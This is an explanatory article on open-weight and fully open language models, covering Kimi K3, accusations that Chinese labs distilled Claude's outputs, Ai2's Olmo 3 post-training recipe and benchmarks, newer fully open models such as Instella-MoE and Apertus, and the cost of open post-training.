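Along with K3's weights, Moonshot published some of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). That is more than most open-weight developers share. But Brand estimates that K3 is so large that loading it for further training takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Few academic groups will therefore be able to experiment on it as they do on small Qwen models.

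Kimi K3.1 Pro has since taken K3's place as the leading open-weight model.

### Did these models learn from Claude and GPT?

Anthropic thinks that its own models contributed to the Chinese labs' success. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs in breach of Anthropic's terms. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Alibaba was not among the accused. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

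Anthropic says that the rapid advances of these labs depend "in significant part" on American models. It presents evidence of who sent the requests and which capabilities the senders wanted, mainly coding, reasoning and tool use, but it does not estimate how much the requests improved the labs' models. Anthropic also competes with these labs and cites the episode as an argument for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

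As a rough comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1's main round of SFT, so 150,000 exchanges would have been a modest addition. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could supply a large SFT dataset, though perhaps one with far fewer than 3.4 million examples, because a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges.

In July 2026 the technology writer Ben Thompson argued that distillation matters more as labs do more reinforcement learning. According to Lambert and Brand, his idea is that labs can use a strong American model to grade each step of an agent's attempt and determine what to reward. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading.

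Lambert thinks Thompson has it backwards. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that a competitor's outputs are mainly useful for SFT, where they give a model its first examples of a new skill. Such examples would help with physics research problems, for instance, where the American labs are far ahead. The developer must then go through a long process of filtering, generating more data and reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He also considers a frontier model too slow and expensive to use as a grader. A large reinforcement learning run involves millions of attempts, and he recalls 20 to 40 million for one American lab's final run. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of that.

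The cost argument is convincing if a lab sends every attempt to Claude, but a lab could instead collect 100,000 of Claude's judgements and train a cheap grader of its own on them. Lambert himself thinks DeepSeek may have been doing something like this, or just running a small experiment. Anthropic also says that labs can ask a strong model to write tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, a use that Lambert's argument largely leaves out. Lambert says that good prompts are often the hardest thing to get, so help with those could be worth more than help with the answers.

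Lambert also argues that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers building open SFT datasets have repeatedly tried to replace QwQ-32B as a teacher with something newer and better, without much success, and nobody knows why. Lambert says that even with unlimited reasoning examples from Claude, he would not be sure that training an Olmo model on them would make it smarter. MiniMax apparently had more faith in strong teachers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

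The timing supports Lambert's case on K3, because Fable 5, the model K3 nearly matched, came out too late to have been much use as a teacher. But Lambert believes that Chinese labs do use some earlier Claude models for SFT data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges its post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Distillation could explain that difference, but so could Moonshot being good at post-training.

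Lambert and Brand point to other reasons for the labs' success. Chinese labs have obtained more chips in the past year, and with fewer customers to serve, they can use more of their computing power for training. Catching up is also cheaper than going first. They also argue that if copying outputs were enough, anyone could match Kimi K3 by training on its answers, and nobody has.

A lab could settle much of this by running the same post-training twice on one base model, changing only whether the SFT examples came from the latest Claude or from an older open model. Brand doubts that anyone able to run this experiment would publish the result. Until someone does, Lambert's view that distillation helps with particular skills but doesn't explain the models' overall strength seems more likely. He advocates open models, but he has also built post-training recipes himself and describes in detail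 what distillation failed to do for them.

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, is more concerned with who pays. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that if the accusations are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking" on the closed labs' spending. Lambert's explanation leads to a milder version of the same worry. If catching up is cheap because somebody else has already found out what works, the open-weight labs depend on the closed ones even if they never train on Claude's output.

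A fully open lab publishes its training data, so it could not secretly train on Claude's outputs in violation of Anthropic's terms. It can still learn from open-weight models, as Ai2 did when it trained Olmo 3 partly on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek.

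## Olmo 3 and the case for and against fully open post-training

In November 2025, ten months after DeepSeek released R1, Ai2 released Olmo 3 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In Ai2's own comparison, it was the strongest fully open reasoning model to date. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the release includes the weights, checkpoints from every stage, all the training data, the training and testing code, and the logs. Ai2 also published the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which it chose the pre-training data, so other groups can make their own selection. Groups that cannot afford a full run can use smaller samples.

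One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Ai2 removed any prompts that overlapped with the base model's training text, so researchers can test new methods on the model without the leaked questions that confounded the experiments on Qwen2.5.

### How Ai2 trained the reasoning model

Olmo 3's three post-training stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR) come from Tülu 3, a family of models that Ai2 released in November 2024 with their data, code and infrastructure, as GeekWire reported. Ai2 then applied Tülu 3's practices to OLMo 2, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and added long reasoning for Olmo 3.

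For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Ai2 used about 2.25 million examples. Many of the questions came from earlier public datasets such as OpenThoughts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the maths and programming solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers to the chat and safety prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated tests for filtering out faulty code. Ai2 also removed answers that named another developer or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values.

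**DPO.** By this point imitation had stopped helping. When Ai2 continued SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, the model got worse. So the team paired each of those answers with one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and trained Olmo to prefer the first. For a prompt x with a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, DPO minimises

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

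Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β sets how far the model may move. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so the better answer can be useful even if it is no better than what Olmo would have written, as long as the other is clearly worse. Ai2 used 200,000 prompts for this stage.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used roughly 100,000 prompts in maths, programming, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers to the first three kinds, and a language model judged the chat responses. Ai2 used GRPO with several published fixes, some of them from DAPO. One fix was to stop dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. If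 one attempt in eight is correct, it raises the correct attempt's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, but if four are correct, it raises theirs only from 0.5 to 1.

After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 chips, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The scores were still improving, but the team stopped because it had run out of computing power.

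The table gives Ai2's results in per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
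| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |

Olmo 3 matched Qwen3-32B in competition maths about seven months after Alibaba released it, using a sixth as much training text. It still trailed Qwen in programming, logic and science. Its large lead on IFBench is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of Olmo 3's authors also led the work on that test and Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on similar instructions.

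The smaller Olmo was further behind, scoring 46.2% on GPQA against 57.7% for Qwen3-8B, and 66.5% on ZebraLogic against 85.2%. Ettinger and colleagues think it trails on knowledge tests mainly because Alibaba distilled the small Qwen3 models from the largest one.

Olmo 3 relies heavily on distillation. It already scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after the SFT stage, in which it mostly imitated Qwen and DeepSeek models, and its preference pairs also came from Qwen. Anyone can download those models' answers and repeat Ai2's training, but only Alibaba can repeat the training of QwQ-32B. Olmo 3 is therefore good evidence that a fully open lab can follow the open-weight labs at a distance, but little evidence of how well the same lab would do without their models.

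### Newer fully open models

AMD's Instella-MoE, from September 2026, shows how much one open release can help the next. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) says that AMD pre-trained it on public datasets, many of them from Nvidia. For the later stages, AMD relied heavily on Ai2's data, including Olmo 3's SFT examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning prompts. Instella-MoE therefore also learned from QwQ-32B, R1 and Qwen3.

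AMD also tried the multi-teacher distillation that DeepSeek used for V4, but on a much smaller scale, with each run needing only 24 chips. It first used reinforcement learning to train a specialist in following instructions. The specialist's score on IFEval, another instruction-following test, rose from 77.1% to 84.1%, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 73.2% to 65.2%. AMD then trained the final model with two teachers. The specialist gave feedback on instruction-following prompts, and the model as it was before the specialist training gave feedback on everything else. The final model scored 83.7% on IFEval and 73.4% on AIME 2025, so it kept nearly all of the gain and lost nothing in maths.

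AMD compared the finished model with others that use a few billion parameters per token.

| Test | Instella-MoE (fully open) | Olmo 3 7B Think (fully open) | Gemma 4 E4B (open-weight) | Qwen3.5-4B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 51.9 | 57.6 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | 83.7 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 64.5 |
| GPQA | 61.2 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 69.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3 | 79.1 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
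| Average of 12 tests | 73.2 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 69.7 |

The fully open models have the best averages, mostly because of their maths scores, while Qwen3.5-4B is well ahead on science and general knowledge. The averages may overstate the fully open models' lead. Liu and colleagues label the Gemma models as thinking but not the Qwen ones, so Qwen3.5-4B may have answered without reasoning at length.

In October 2026 the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The project uses only openly available data and respects websites' requests not to be crawled, including requests made after the crawl. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model followed instructions better than every model it was compared with, including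 open-weight ones, and that its optional reasoning mode raised its maths scores by up to 20 points. But the paper also says that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities", and describes closing that gap as the project's purpose.

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, falls between the fully open and the open-weight models because Nvidia released much but not all of its data. Its post-training, which includes two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers, is closer to a frontier recipe than Olmo's or Instella-MoE's.

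The fully open models are all much smaller than Kimi K3. Apertus 70B has 1/40 as many parameters, and Instella-MoE uses about 1/37 as many per token. Their results therefore don't show whether a fully open recipe would work at Kimi K3's scale.

### From open weights to open recipes

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have shown that a lab can come close to the closed frontier and still give its weights away. To conclude that a fully open project could do the same, one has to make three further assumptions:

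1. The methods in published reports are enough to get similar results.
2. Public data, prompts and graders can replace the private ones.
3. An open project can pay for the computing power and the staff.

Lambert himself makes some of the best arguments for optimism. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he points out that the closed labs' lead did not grow from late 2025 on, despite their greater computing power. If the Chinese labs could make up for having less computing power, perhaps an open project could too.

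But the open project's disadvantage is much larger. The computing needed for pre-training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, pre-training DeepSeek-V4 took about nine times as much computing as pre-training the larger Olmo 3.

His second argument is that labs save computing by sharing research. In *How open model ecosystems compound* (May 2026), Lambert cites estimates from Ai2 and Epoch AI that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes to research and development rather than the final training run. Chinese labs publish detailed reports and talk to one another, so each can skip experiments that another has already done. Closed labs read the same reports but gain less from them, because they are usually some months ahead. A fully open lab is further behind and should gain more.

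Open-weight teachers help in a similar way. Ai2 and AMD both got millions of worked solutions from models that other companies had paid to train. This makes the second assumption easier to meet for SFT data, where a new project can start with Ai2's examples and add its own. It helps less with reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and graders. Lambert's *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026) lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the questions that researchers have badly neglected.

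Closed labs also get tasks that no open project can download, because millions of people use their coding agents at work. Interconnects describes this use as the first clear technical area where closed labs could dominate, perhaps by training directly on users' feedback.

### Diverging recipes

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on Olmo 3's post-training, discussed its limits on Interconnects in June 2026. Lambert had recently left Ai2, and it was Timbers's last day there. Lambert argued that open and frontier recipes diverged after Tülu 3. In 2024 the simple three-stage recipe gave results fairly close to those of the big labs' more complicated ones. He thinks the recipe "just doesn't really apply" to a reasoning model that works as an agent.

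He also explained that Olmo 3 took ten months because Ai2 fitted reasoning into its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's pipeline. He thinks rebuilding R1's pipeline is easier, but that a team doing so runs out of improvements sooner. Timbers was less critical. He thought Olmo 3 was only a few months late, since about six months would have been a good time for such a project.

Lambert blames Ai2's small size for much of this. Ai2 had too few people to give each specialist model its own team, and he says Olmo 3 already pushed the limits of what Ai2 could organise. He suspects that staff numbers explain much of the difference between fully open recipes and company recipes, although this explanation never appears in papers.

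Even the choice of DPO may follow from Ai2's position. Most leading labs have dropped the method. Lambert guesses that DPO mainly corrects minor flaws left by imitating other companies' models, so labs that generate their own SFT data need it less. Timbers suspects that fashion plays a part. Reinforcement learning from human preferences has also gone out of style, but Nvidia's earlier Nemotron 3 Super still included a traditional stage of it, which brought large gains.

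Lambert's survey of recipes includes some evidence against his argument. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's on GLM-5 both describe fairly simple sequences of SFT and reinforcement learning, with no merging of many specialists. Both companies were among the leading open-weight developers, so a simple recipe does not rule out a strong model, though Lambert warns that the labs may have left things out. He also doubts that an R1-style recipe would have helped models as small as Olmo's. That fits DeepSeek's finding that a 32-billion-parameter model gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. The lower ceiling would matter mainly for a much larger Olmo, which nobody has trained.

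The first assumption, that published methods are enough, looks partly right. Multi-teacher distillation went from Xiaomi's paper in January to AMD's fully open release in September. But each team had to solve problems that the reports did not cover. When AMD applied Ai2's DPO recipe to its mixture-of-experts model, the scores fell. The cause was a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the model's sub-networks. During DPO, 54% of tokens changed their main sub-network with the mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off.

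Nvidia found that it could not simply merge teachers from very different training pipelines. Lambert would like the company to release the teachers so that outsiders can study the problem. The reports also contradict each other on some points. Timbers noted that, of the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports, one recommends starting reinforcement learning with more random answers and reducing the randomness later, while the other recommends the reverse.

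### Who could pay for it

More recently, in his talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* at Cornell on 20 November 2026, Lambert said that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. He compared this to the state of pre-training in early 2023. He said the problem is solvable, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

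His slides include a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026, the share for post-training rises from 5% to 55%, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. Both companies also have far more computing power than in 2024, so the amount they use for post-training grows much more than elevenfold.

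Longer tasks are one reason. During one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many tasks also need another language model to grade them.

For Olmo 3, by contrast, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ai2 needed to train the larger model on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the full 56 days at $2.75 million. If that was a fifth of the total, as the 80% estimate for research and development implies, the project cost nearly $14 million in computing, plus salaries. A public institute or a foundation could afford that, but it would not pay for a model like Kimi K3. AI companies now spend most of their money on post-training, which Ai2 kept short.

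Lambert now directs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit that builds open post-training recipes and would benefit if funders agreed that money is the main obstacle. But he also co-led Olmo, so his criticism of Olmo 3 is criticism of his own work. The compute figures and AMD's small-scale success also suggest that scale is a bigger obstacle than secret methods. Still, his diagnosis seems to me only partly right, because money would buy chips and staff but not the closed labs' users.

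To cover the cost, Lambert proposes a consortium in which several organisations pay for one shared open model. In *How open model ecosystems compound*, he suggests that this may become the only affordable way to compete at the frontier with open models. In mid-2026 he also expected the Chinese labs to run into funding difficulties as early as the end of the year. If that led them to stop releasing weights, fully open projects could keep using the teacher models they already have, but those teachers would fall further behind the frontier with each new closed model.
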